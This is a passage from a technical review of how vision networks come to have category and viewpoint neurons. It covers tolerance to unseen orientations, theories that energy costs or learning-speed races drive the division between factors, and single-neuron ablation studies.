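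Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training. They suggest that it provides a crude shortcut, because early and late layers respond to images similarly at this stage, and late layers can reuse class information from early ones. But when the researchers removed the penalty after the first few passes, networks slowly recovered over more than 20 passes, so early selectivity seems helpful but not essential. A penalty this strong may also disrupt an untrained network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. At α = −1, the timing of the penalty's start made little difference.

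None of this shows when neurons become tolerant to viewpoint, since a neuron can be selective without being invariant. The late accuracy gains in Sakai and colleagues' long training runs suggest that tolerance may come later, but accuracy does not directly measure tolerance in individual neurons.

*IRIS* (2026) does track neurons, but it measures their selectivity for the orientation of patterns in a picture, not their viewpoint tolerance. It examined OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, which relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters across it. The early layers were the most selective for orientation and settled very early in training, while deeper layers lost this selectivity gradually. The gradual loss would fit a slow growth of tolerance to in-plane rotation, but it is little evidence about tolerance to seeing an object from another side.

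### Fifty objects, some seen from every side

*Deep Learning for Single-View Instance Recognition* had already reported in 2015 that networks first trained on many views of one set of objects became better at recognising other objects from new viewpoints, even with only one training image of each.

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) looked for the neurons behind this effect. Each network learned to name 50 objects from 200,000 computer-generated images, 4,000 per object. The objects were 50 models of aeroplane, 50 models of car, or 50 abstract shapes like those in mental rotation tests. Each object was its own category, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

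The training images showed between 10 and 40 of the objects, called fully seen, in all orientations. The others were partially seen. In their training images, one angle of rotation varied over its full range while the other two stayed within narrow limits. This band covers about half a percent of the possible combinations of the three angles. The test images showed the partially seen objects in orientations outside the band.

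The team used ResNet-18 for most experiments and repeated the aeroplane experiments with DenseNet, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. They trained each network for at least 100 passes and ran every experiment five times with different choices of fully seen objects.

Accuracy on the new orientations rose with the number of fully seen objects, although the number of images stayed the same. It also rose when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partially seen ones were abstract shapes, or the reverse. Networks did best on orientations close to the training band, on in-plane rotations of the training views, and sometimes on views with a silhouette similar to a training view's, such as an aeroplane from behind when training had shown it from the front. On other orientations, average accuracy was at or below chance.

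Cooper and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Any change from one orientation to another is a single rotation by an angle *φ* about some axis *e*. If *c* is the direction of the camera's axis, the two main parts of the formula are:

- small-angle similarity: A = 1 − φ / 180°
- in-plane similarity: E = |c · e|

E is 1 if the object turns about the camera's axis and 0 if it turns about an axis at right angles to it. For each new orientation, the formula uses the highest value of each part over all the training orientations. With only one training view, a frontal view of an aeroplane, the values would be:

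| New view | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| Turned 18° to one side | 0.9 | 0 |
| Turned 90° to one side | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rotated 90° in the picture plane | 0.5 | 1 |
| Upside down in the picture plane | 0 | 1 |

Two more terms apply the same measures to silhouettes. The formula passes each of the four values through an S-shaped curve and adds up the results. Its predictions correlated above 0.8 with accuracy in every condition. The researchers chose the curves' constants to maximise this correlation, so it reflects how well the formula describes the existing pattern more than how well it would predict a new one. Simpler versions fitted less well, and the silhouette terms added little.

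As networks saw more objects from every side, in-plane similarity predicted accuracy better and small-angle similarity predicted it worse. Seeing more objects from every side therefore helped mostly with in-plane rotations.

### How tolerance could spread between objects

Cooper and colleagues propose that tolerance spreads through neurons tuned to parts that several objects share. Suppose a fully seen aeroplane has a T-shaped tail. Training shows the tail at every angle with the same correct name, so a neuron that detects it can lower the loss by responding at many angles. A partially seen aeroplane with a similar tail also activates this neuron, and training gives the final layer a positive weight from the neuron to that aeroplane's name. When a test image shows the second aeroplane rotated by 90 degrees, an angle missing from its training images, the neuron still responds and gives the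 final layer some of the evidence it needs to name the aeroplane.

To test this, the team compared each neuron's average response to an object within the training band, *a*, with its average response to the same object in a set of new orientations, *b*:

δ = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

A neuron with averages of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.8, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2. But a neuron with averages of 0.01 and 0.01 scores a perfect 1, even though it hardly responds. Cooper and colleagues therefore counted a neuron for a given object only if both averages reached the 95th percentile of activity across all neurons and images.

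The threshold removes silent neurons, but it also removes some neurons whose failures the score should detect. A threshold of 0.2, for example, would exclude the neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, which would otherwise lower the network's score. A network could therefore have a high score because a few neurons respond evenly, even if many others stop responding in new orientations.

The threshold also doesn't exclude neurons that respond strongly to every object. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) gives an extreme example, an untrained network that looks invariant because it represents all objects in nearly the same way. The study corrects for this by accounting for how similar the responses to different objects are.

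With these reservations, the scores fit the proposal. Across experiments, invariance for partially seen objects rose with accuracy, and it was higher in the orientations where the formula predicted success. Invariance scores for fully seen and partially seen objects were also closely related, and most pairs differed by no more than about 0.1.

The networks named fully seen objects almost perfectly in all orientations. Yet even for these objects, neurons were less invariant between the training band and the orientations where the networks failed to recognise partially seen objects. This may explain why tolerance stopped spreading, since tolerance that never formed for fully seen objects can't spread to partially seen ones. It also means that a network can recognise an object from every side without neurons that respond evenly to all of its views.

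The two groups of objects may match closely for another reason. An in-plane rotation leaves every visible part of an object in the picture, while a turn from front to side hides some parts and reveals others. This could make neurons more invariant to in-plane rotation for all objects, whether or not tolerance spreads between objects. The rise in accuracy with the number of fully seen objects is better evidence of spreading, because it shows that experience with other objects affects accuracy. A more direct test would be to switch off the neurons that are tolerant for fully seen objects and check whether accuracy falls for partially seen ones. Another would be to follow both groups during training to see whether tolerance develops first for fully seen objects.

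In further controls with ResNet-18, neither pretraining on ImageNet nor halving the number of images meaningfully changed the pattern. Adding random in-plane rotations to all the training images made accuracy high on the orientations that had already benefited, because these were now effectively part of the training data. Cooper and colleagues speculate that other rotations are harder because parts of an object become hidden as it turns.

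The networks learned only to name objects, so the proposal concerns neurons for identity that tolerate changes of viewpoint. It doesn't explain viewpoint neurons.

### Recognition without invariant neurons

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, had already asked whether a network that recognises altered images must have invariant neurons. A revised version appeared in 2023 with Hojin Jang as first author. The researchers altered photographs in twelve ways, including blur, noise, changes of colour and in-plane rotation by 90 or 180 degrees. They trained networks on both normal and altered photographs of some categories, but only normal photographs of the rest. AlexNet learned to recognise 388 people from their faces, and ResNet-18 learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

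Accuracy on altered images of the first group of categories was high whether or not neurons were invariant. It was close to 100% when very few categories were shown altered in training, because the alteration itself narrowed the answer to those few. For example, if only one person's photographs are blurred in training, a network can learn to label any blurred photograph as that person. The networks therefore tended to mistake altered images of other categories for one of those few.

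The same shortcut could explain why accuracy sometimes fell below chance in Cooper and colleagues' experiments. During training, only fully seen objects appeared at orientations outside the training band, so when a partially seen object was tested at one of those orientations, the orientation was evidence against the correct answer. In Madan and colleagues' balanced grids, a viewpoint can't single out a category in this way once diversity is high.

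For categories that were never altered in training, accuracy rose with invariance, and both rose as more of the other categories were altered. Zaidi and colleagues measured invariance with the same formula as Cooper and colleagues, but counted a neuron if it was active for either version of an image. This test is stricter because a neuron that stopped responding to the altered version lowered the score. Zaidi and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence that invariance drives robustness to new combinations. However, altering more categories could have raised invariance and accuracy separately, as could data diversity in Madan and colleagues' study.

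Only 10 to 20% of neurons were active for a typical image. Silencing all the others reduced accuracy by less than 1% overall, whereas silencing the active ones made it very low. This shows that recognition depends on the active neurons, but not that it depends on their invariance.

### Gaps between the training angles

Tolerance to in-plane rotation spread most between objects in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, but it spread among the least in Zaidi and colleagues' experiments on faces. There, even when nearly all the people had appeared rotated in training, accuracy on rotated faces of the remaining people rose by only a few percentage points. Cooper and colleagues compared in-plane rotations with turns that reveal a new side of the object, while Zaidi and colleagues compared them with changes such as blur. Cooper and colleagues also trained on some objects at all angles, whereas Zaidi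 and colleagues used faces that were either upright or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, with no angles in between.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, show why such gaps could matter. They trained networks on handwritten digits rotated in-plane to evenly spaced angles, but left out the upright version of one digit. With eight angles, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing images than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but adding angles did, and the networks succeeded once there were enough of them.

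Their theory describes infinitely wide networks, for which training is equivalent to kernel regression. The prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights based on how similar the training images are to the new one. If there are eight angles and the upright 5 is missing from training, the nearest remaining 5s are tilted by 45 degrees, and an upright 6 may look more like the test image than they do. With 36 angles, the nearest 5s are only 10 degrees away. In this account, the network succeeds because it has seen similar pictures of the same digit, not because it has learned from other digits that rotation leaves identity unchanged.

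This seems to contradict the proposal that tolerance spreads through shared parts, but the theory excludes that process. In an infinitely wide network, the measure of similarity between images stays fixed during training, so no neuron can become more tolerant of a tail at new angles. Networks of ordinary size can change their features, although the ones Perin and Deny trained still behaved much as the theory predicts. Nearby views of the same object also can't explain all of Cooper and colleagues' results, since some of the successful in-plane rotations were far from the training band.

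The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Cooper and colleagues stress that accuracy on some new orientations was well above 2%, while Perin and Deny stress that accuracy on the missing digits was well below accuracy on familiar ones. Both can be true if a network has acquired some tolerance from other objects, but too little to be reliable.

*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) also reports that tolerance spread poorly. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues trained networks on datasets with many images of some classes and few of others, and studied changes that affect all classes alike, such as lighting or background. The networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even after adjustments for the imbalance. Cooper and colleagues used 4,000 images of each partially seen object, so their design may have been unusually favourable to the spread of tolerance.

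### Unusual views in large models

Cooper and colleagues' networks were small by current standards, and larger training sets contain many more views. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on larger sets is enough for networks to recognize objects in unusual poses. The study used computer-generated images of 51 everyday objects, upright or rotated in three dimensions, and offered two possible names for each.

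| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Humans, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Humans, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

One of the image-only networks was trained on 3.6 billion pictures but reached only 70.1% on rotated objects. The test was somewhat biased against networks, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. On the remaining rotated images, the five networks averaged 80.0%, while humans with unlimited time were still nearly perfect.

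Gemini's result shows that a large model can do well on this test, but not why. Ollikka and colleagues note that its training data may have included more rotated objects, or even these same objects, which were available online. They also cite Abbas and Deny (2023), in which networks trained with in-plane rotations did well on those rotations but still did poorly when objects were rotated in depth. This finding agrees with Cooper and colleagues' control.

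People needed extra time for the rotated objects, which may reflect repeated processing in the brain. Some layers of CORnet-S also process their own output repeatedly, but the network showed the same limits as the others in Cooper and colleagues' experiments, so repetition alone is evidently not enough to overcome those limits.

Some failures happen simply because the image lacks the necessary information. A painting seen exactly edge-on is a thin line, and no amount of tolerance to viewpoint can recover what it depicts. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguished such accidental views from views that are merely unfamiliar. They studied nine large vision models and looked for viewpoints where a small camera movement caused a large change in a model's features. They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on videos of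 real objects. Its first choice was the correct name for 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of unfamiliar views and 48.4% of accidental views.

The nine models' accidental views overlapped moderately, with an average of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap for unfamiliar views was only 0.12. Accidental views depend on an object's shape, which is the same for every model. The low overlap for unfamiliar views suggests that they depend on what each model has learned.

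These studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may recognise unusual views better. Reporting the viewpoint is a separate ability, and models were still weak at it in October 2026. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine openly available models that process both images and text. Their average accuracy was 84.2% at telling whether an object had rotated, but only 39.2% at judging roughly how far. On the second task, guessing would score 33.3%, and humans scored 88.9%. Proprietary models scored higher but showed the same pattern. *RotBench* (2025) found that models had trouble even with in-plane rotation. Several could identify upright and upside-down photographs but had difficulty telling a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one. These results don't rule out viewpoint neurons, because a model might have neurons that respond to the angle but be unable to put it into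 words.

Training on several views of the same scene may overcome the limit on tolerance to rotation in depth. VGGT, a transformer, learns from sets of images to predict where each camera was and the distance to everything in the picture. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) gave it three images, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of another object. They used its confidence in matching each pair to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and humans 78.9%, which was not a significant difference. DINOv2, the image model that supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5%, although the researchers had to compare its features in a different way.

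VGGT was not trained specifically for this task and had no built-in rules of geometry. But it could compare two views directly, whereas Cooper and colleagues' networks had to name an object from a single picture. Bonnen and colleagues did not measure how individual neurons responded to category or viewpoint, so it is unclear whether VGGT succeeds by using neurons that respond to an object from every side or by matching parts between the images.

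## 2019 to 2026: theories of why neurons divide between factors

A final layer can recover category and viewpoint from neurons that mix the two, so the network doesn't need separate neurons to answer correctly. Theories of the division are therefore based on some other advantage of keeping the factors apart. One theory concerns how much activity a layer needs to represent both factors, and another concerns how quickly different kinds of neuron learn. Researchers developed both theories using networks much simpler than ResNet-18 and did not design them to explain category and viewpoint neurons, so applying them here takes some inference.

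### Twenty tasks in one network

An early clue came from recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. In 2019, a team of neuroscientists trained such networks on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The tasks included reporting a stimulus's direction, reporting the opposite direction, and comparing two stimuli across a delay. An input signal specified the task. The main networks had 256 recurrent neurons, any of which could take part in every task.

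To find out which neurons served which tasks, the team ran each task with many stimuli and calculated the variance of each neuron's responses, called the task variance. It is zero for a neuron that responds identically to every stimulus in a task, and 2/3 for a neuron that responds to three stimuli with 0, 1 and 2. The team then grouped neurons with similar variances across the 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters in an example network.

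Many clusters served a process that several tasks shared. In two of the tasks, for instance, the network received two kinds of evidence and had to ignore one. One group of neurons handled the first kind, another handled the second, and a third took part in both decisions. Switching off the first group ruined the task that relied on it and left the other decision tasks intact, while switching off the third impaired all the decision tasks.

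The team also trained 256 networks with different designs. The activation function, which converts a neuron's summed input into its response, affected the number of clusters most. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a modified tanh that replaces negative values with zero, had only two, the minimum the method could return. The modified tanh never gives a negative response, so non-negative responses evidently weren't enough to produce clusters. Both versions of tanh level off for large inputs, whereas ReLU and softplus keep rising, but the team couldn't explain why this mattered. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the simpler of the two recurrent architectures never learned all 20 tasks with either version of tanh.

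These networks divided their neurons when they learned the tasks together. When they learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protected weights important for earlier tasks, more neurons served both of the evidence tasks. But in Madan and colleagues' Shared networks, joint training weakened specialisation. One likely reason is that the networks that divided their neurons received a task signal, which inhibited neurons the current task didn't need. A Shared network has no such signal and must report both category and viewpoint for every image.

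The 2019 experiments are useful here mainly because they show that how neurons divide between factors depends on how a neuron converts input into response. They used no photographs or rendered objects, and did not vary data diversity or the weights of the losses.

### The cost of mixing factors

Suppose one neuron represents a factor *c* and another represents a factor *v*. Without an activation function, a network could replace them with neurons for (c + v)/√2 and (c − v)/√2. The total squared activity and the size of the weights needed to read out *c* and *v* would stay the same, so nothing would favour the separate neurons.

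In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) showed how a ReLU can break this tie by keeping responses from falling below zero. If a neuron's response is a weighted sum of factors, it needs an added constant large enough to keep its lowest value at zero. This raises the response to every image, and a neuron that mixes factors can need a larger constant.

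Let *c* be +1 for the Thunderbird and −1 for the Lancer, and let *v* be +1 for the side view and −1 for the front view. The table shows two separate neurons and two versions of a mixed one.

| Image | c + 1 | v + 1 | c + v + 2 | c + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird, side | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Thunderbird, front | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lancer, side | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lancer, front | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

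If all four images occur equally often, the mixed neuron needs the constant of 2. Its average squared response, which the theory treats as its energy, is (16 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 6. The separate neurons have an energy of 2 each, so splitting the mixed neuron reduces the total energy from 6 to 4.

If the training set has no front view of the Lancer, the mixed neuron needs no constant, and its energy falls to 4/3. The separate neurons with the lowest energy are now 1 − c, which responds to the Lancer, and 1 − v, which responds to the front view. Each has an energy of 4/3, so the mixed neuron uses half as much energy as the two together. On this training set, the mixed neuron in the last column is a combination neuron, because it responds to only one of the three images, the Thunderbird from the side.

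This neuron can't replace the two separate ones, because it gives the same response to a Thunderbird seen from the front and a Lancer seen from the side. The argument is about small changes to a whole layer. If mixing uses less energy for some pair of weights, the layer can save energy by moving a little of its encoding of *c* and *v* into a mixed neuron.

Whittington and colleagues proved that separate neurons minimise energy when the factors are statistically independent and the total variance of the responses is fixed. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, extended the result to factors that aren't independent. Their layer has to represent the factors exactly, with non-negative responses that are linear in the factors, while keeping both squared activity and squared weights low. Let *sⱼ* be factor *j*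 minus its average, with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best layer keeps the factors separate if and only if every possible mixture, with weights *wⱼ*, satisfies:

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

The minimum and the average, shown by angle brackets, are taken over the training examples. The first term is the square of the constant that the mixed neuron needs, and the second adjusts for correlation between the factors. The right-hand side is the sum of the squares of the constants that separate neurons need. With all four car images and equal weights, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so the condition holds. Without the frontal Lancer, the left side for the mixture c + v is −4/9 and the right side is 8/9, so the condition fails and the best layer contains mixed neurons.

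A simpler rule follows from this condition. Factors separate if every combination of their extreme values occurs in the data, even if the factors are correlated. But in practice, a combination may be too rare to keep the factors separate. In one simulation with four combinations, Dorrell and colleagues made one occur only 1% of the time. When the penalty for errors was low enough, the network stopped representing that combination accurately and mixed the factors.

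### Tests of the cost account

Dorrell and colleagues tested the theory on a task similar to the "what" and "where" problem of 1989. A network with 25 hidden ReLU units had to report two factors with nine values each, and its loss penalised squared activity and squared weights:

L = L(what) + L(where) + λ(squared weights + squared activity)

When training included all 81 combinations, the hidden units divided between the two factors. Removing a single combination from one corner of the grid did not change this, but removing more from the same corner produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonal, from the centre outwards, also made the factors statistically dependent but did not produce mixed units. Without both the ReLU and the penalties, units responded to mixtures of the factors even when the grid was complete.

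In Whittington and colleagues' experiments, networks with five hidden layers first had to undo a nonlinear distortion of their inputs. Early layers mixed the factors and later ones separated them. Specialisation scores similarly rose from layer to layer in Madan and colleagues' networks.

Both teams also ran experiments on images, using autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct images, instead of classifiers. Whittington and colleagues found that adding a ReLU to a standard autoencoder improved its separation of the six factors underlying computer-generated scenes. Dorrell and colleagues trained another kind of autoencoder on 12,288 images with six varying factors. Removing combinations from the corners again caused more mixing than removing them from the centre or adding correlations. Each unit in this autoencoder took one of ten fixed values, so the result only indirectly supports a theory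 about ReLU neurons.

Neither paper applies the theory to category neurons and viewpoint neurons. It seems to predict the observed effect of data diversity, because a fuller grid leaves fewer missing combinations that could make mixing efficient. But car models have no natural order, so a grid of cars has no meaningful corners. For factors with several dimensions, such as a separate label for each car, Dorrell and colleagues proved only that factors separate if all combinations occur. The proof doesn't cover grids with missing combinations, and Madan and colleagues' training grids always lacked at least one combination per category.

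### When a combination neuron costs no more

The theory has a more serious problem when applied to ReLU networks. Whittington and colleagues had to correct their second theorem, which concerns networks that receive mixtures of the factors instead of the factors themselves, by adding a requirement that responses be linear in the factors. Their counterexample to the original version uses pairs of neurons, one for the positive part of a mixture and one for the negative part. One neuron in each pair is silent whenever the other responds, so neither needs an added constant. In this example, the mixed code uses half the energy of the best linear code.

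For the two cars, this code has four neurons, each responding to one combination of car and viewpoint. An alternative code has one neuron each for the Thunderbird, the Lancer, the front and the side. The two codes need exactly the same energy if their output weights have the same total squared size, so energy is no reason to prefer category and viewpoint neurons to combination neurons on a two-by-two grid.

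Larger grids are different. Suppose that in training each category appears from *d* viewpoints and each viewpoint appears with *d* categories. In a network that reports both factors, an image activates either one combination neuron or two specialised neurons. But the combination code needs more neurons, each with its own output weights. To keep the total size of those weights the same as in the specialised code, its neurons must respond more strongly. A rough calculation, not in either paper, gives these energies for combination neurons relative to specialised ones.

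| Viewpoints per category in training, *d* | Network reports category and viewpoint | Network reports category only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The general values are *d*/2 and *d*. The advantage of specialised neurons therefore grows with data diversity, which fits the measurements. The table also suggests why dilution occurs. A combination neuron provides evidence for two answers in a Shared network but only one in each half of a Separate network, so the advantage of specialised neurons is half as large in the Shared network.

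The calculation compares only pure codes and ignores the computation needed in earlier layers to produce the responses. It also assumes that training favours low activity and small weights, which Madan and colleagues' loss doesn't reward directly. Because the theory assumes that the network represents both factors exactly, its condition doesn't depend on the relative importance of the two tasks. It therefore doesn't explain why the numbers of category and viewpoint neurons became uneven when Madan and colleagues changed the loss weights.

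### The race between pathways

Learning speed could favour some neurons even without a penalty on activity. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, studied networks that are linear except for gates, which switch parts of the network on or off for each input. They could calculate how the weights of these networks change throughout training.

The central step is visible in a path with only two weights, *a* into a neuron and *b* out of it. The path's output is *ab*, and the correct output is 1. If the neuron serves *n* equally common kinds of image, and all need the same output, the weights change at rates proportional to:

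- n · b(1 − ab) for *a*
- n · a(1 − ab) for *b*

With both weights at 0.1, each kind of image adds 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 to each weight's correction, so a neuron that serves four kinds receives four times the correction of a neuron that serves one. The difference compounds because the correction to each weight is proportional to the neuron's other weight. While both neurons' weights are small, those of the neuron serving four kinds grow 16-fold in the time the other neuron's weights take to double.

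If two neurons contribute to the same answers, the one that learns faster soon produces most of the correct output. This leaves less error to correct, so the slower neuron's updates shrink. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race in which the pathways that serve the most cases come to dominate.

The main example has several groups of inputs and several groups of outputs. Each task connects one input group to one output group, and the underlying problem is the same for every pair. A network could learn a dedicated pathway for each pair or send all pairs through one shared hidden pathway. Both solutions fit the training data, but only the shared pathway works for pairs that training left out.

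With ten input groups and ten output groups, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the pairs. Below that level, dedicated pathways learned almost as fast as shared ones, and errors on the untrained pairs were large. In a smaller simulation, the first hidden layer responded almost identically to the same item whichever input group it arrived through, although no term in the loss rewarded this form of invariance.

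Saxe and colleagues then used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each task paired one way of altering the input images, such as rotating them, with one way of rearranging the outputs. They used 100 alterations and 100 rearrangements for MNIST, giving 10,000 tasks, and 40 of each for CIFAR-10, giving 1,600. Performance on untrained tasks again became nearly perfect once training covered about 40% of all tasks.

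This test uses images and unseen combinations, but the task differs from naming a car and its viewpoint. Each missing combination paired a familiar change to the input with a familiar rearrangement of the outputs. Gates selected the appropriate input and output pathways, so the network never had to identify the alteration. Saxe and colleagues specified the gates themselves, and their theory doesn't explain how an ordinary network would learn them. But they showed that a gated network's learning curve closely matched that of a ReLU network on a small logical problem, where the output depends on whether two inputs differ.

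### What the race predicts for category and viewpoint

In a network trained only to identify cars, a category neuron receives corrections from every view of its car, so its lead over a combination neuron grows with the number of views in training. This offers an explanation for the effect of data diversity that doesn't assume a preference for low activity.

The category neuron's advantage over a combination neuron is smaller when one network outputs both category and viewpoint. The combination neuron then receives consistent corrections from both outputs, while the category neuron receives them only from the category output, because different views of the same car have different viewpoint labels. If each car appears from *d* viewpoints, the category neuron has roughly *d* sources of correction and the combination neuron has two, which gives a ratio of *d*/2, as in the energy calculation.

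This count is an inference from the theory, and Saxe and colleagues do not discuss it. It explains how joint training could favour combination neurons even when the gradients from the two tasks agree. It also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Sharing a pathway helped Saxe and colleagues' networks with new combinations, whereas sharing layers hurt Madan and colleagues' networks. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, a shared neuron can give the same response across many conditions. Madan and colleagues' two tasks need different responses to the same change, because turning a car changes its viewpoint label but not its name. The race therefore favours neurons shared between views of one car, but not necessarily neurons shared between the two tasks.

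In this account, doubling the weight of the category loss doubles the corrections from the category output, so category neurons should grow faster and take up more of the layer. This agrees with Madan's report of uneven splits under other weightings. The account may also explain why the easier task had more neurons at low diversity, since pathways with a stronger statistical link between input and output learn faster.

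The race occurs only if the starting weights are small. Saxe and colleagues' networks learned the training pairs from both small and large starting weights, but only those with small starting weights succeeded on untrained pairs. With large starting weights, the random features could already fit the training data, so training hardly changed them, much as in Perin and Deny's theory of infinitely wide networks.

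The race does not, however, explain why single neurons specialise, because the equations describe patterns of activity across a layer. If a linear layer represents the car's identity in the same way from every angle, it learns at the same speed whether that representation is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over all of them. The theory can explain why a layer becomes invariant to viewpoint, but something else, such as the penalty on non-negative responses, has to explain why individual neurons become category neurons or viewpoint neurons.

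### Separate structure and separate function

Another possibility is to build the separation into the network. Dorrell and colleagues list *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) among studies that attribute separate modules in linear networks to architectural constraints. But Béna and Goodman found that separate structure does not guarantee separate function unless the separation is extreme. In their networks, specialisation emerged most readily when resources were scarce and the environment's features were clearly separable.

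A Separate network is such an extreme case. Its split ensures that each neuron serves only one task, but the neuron may still not be invariant. Combination neurons remain after the split, though they no longer receive the extra correction from a second output.

The role of scarce resources is less clear. Béna and Goodman's finding resembles Bullinaria's, in which splitting a network became worthwhile when connections were limited. Béna and Goodman's finding suggests that a narrower Shared network might specialise more, but it doesn't lead to a specific prediction about the weights of the two losses. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, however, the condition for separation doesn't depend on the strength of the energy penalty or on the number of neurons, provided there are more neurons than factors. Madan and colleagues trained car networks at several widths, so comparing those networks' specialisation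 scores would directly test whether width matters.

Researchers can also use the loss to encourage modules without building them into the connections. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a loss that makes modules compete to process each input. The modules came to handle meaningful groups of data, and the network was as accurate as one without modules. Training can therefore produce separate functions when the loss rewards them, but this does not explain why Madan and colleagues' neurons divided without such a reward.

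### Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

By the rough counts above, energy and learning speed favour specialised neurons in the same proportion as diversity rises. Measuring diversity more finely would therefore not distinguish the two explanations. Other changes to Madan and colleagues' experiments could, although the predictions for those changes are again inferences.

| Change | Prediction if energy drives the division | Prediction if learning speed drives it |
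|---|---|---|
| Penalise squared activity | More specialisation when categories appear from more than two viewpoints | Little direct effect |
| Start from larger weights | Little effect if training still reaches a low-energy solution | Less invariance |
| Give the category loss more weight | Little effect while both answers stay accurate | More category neurons |
| Allow negative responses | More mixing in single neurons | The layer as a whole can still become invariant |

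No published study of image classifiers appears to have made these comparisons. The second comparison would also be hard to interpret in ResNet-18, because batch normalisation cancels much of the effect of larger weights. A better test would use a network without batch normalisation, or enlarge only the weights of the final layer.

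## 2015 to 2026: whether single neurons are the right thing to measure

The specialisation score treats each neuron as a separate detector. But a neuron can look like a perfect detector and have little effect on the network's answers, and a layer can represent category and viewpoint separately even if every neuron in it mixes them. Researchers have investigated these possibilities by switching neurons off and by reading information from whole layers. In October 2026, an essay mainly about language models reopened the related question of whether individual neurons are natural units.

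### Removing one neuron at a time

If a network depends on its selective neurons, removing one of them should do more damage than removing an unselective one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three networks. They fixed one neuron's response at zero for every image, measured how much the loss on test images rose, and compared the rise with the neuron's selectivity. They measured selectivity with the ratio (P − R) / (P + R) that Madan and colleagues later used.

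| Network | Relation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST digits | Correlation of 0.095 |
| 11-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photographs | Correlation of −0.428, almost all of it from early layers |
| 50-layer ResNet, ImageNet photographs | Selective neurons no more important than others |

The CIFAR-10 correlation is negative, so removing a more selective neuron tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues also tried mutual information, a measure that counts a neuron's information about several classes, and got similar results. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a neuron's importance, and that highly selective neurons might be harmful.

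Training with batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 also uses, made neurons less selective and made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to the removal of many neurons at once. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training images, the five that did best on new images also tolerated removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to rely less on any small group of neurons, at least when the new images come from the same source as the training images. Morcos and colleagues left open what happens when the two sources only partly overlap, as when a network is tested on combinations of category and viewpoint that were left out of training.

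Their test would also overlook viewpoint neurons, which would count as unselective, although a network that reports viewpoint might depend on them heavily.

### Damage to single classes

Removing a neuron that helps with only a few classes may barely change a network's overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the loss of accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

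One AlexNet neuron responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. The overall drop is small because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

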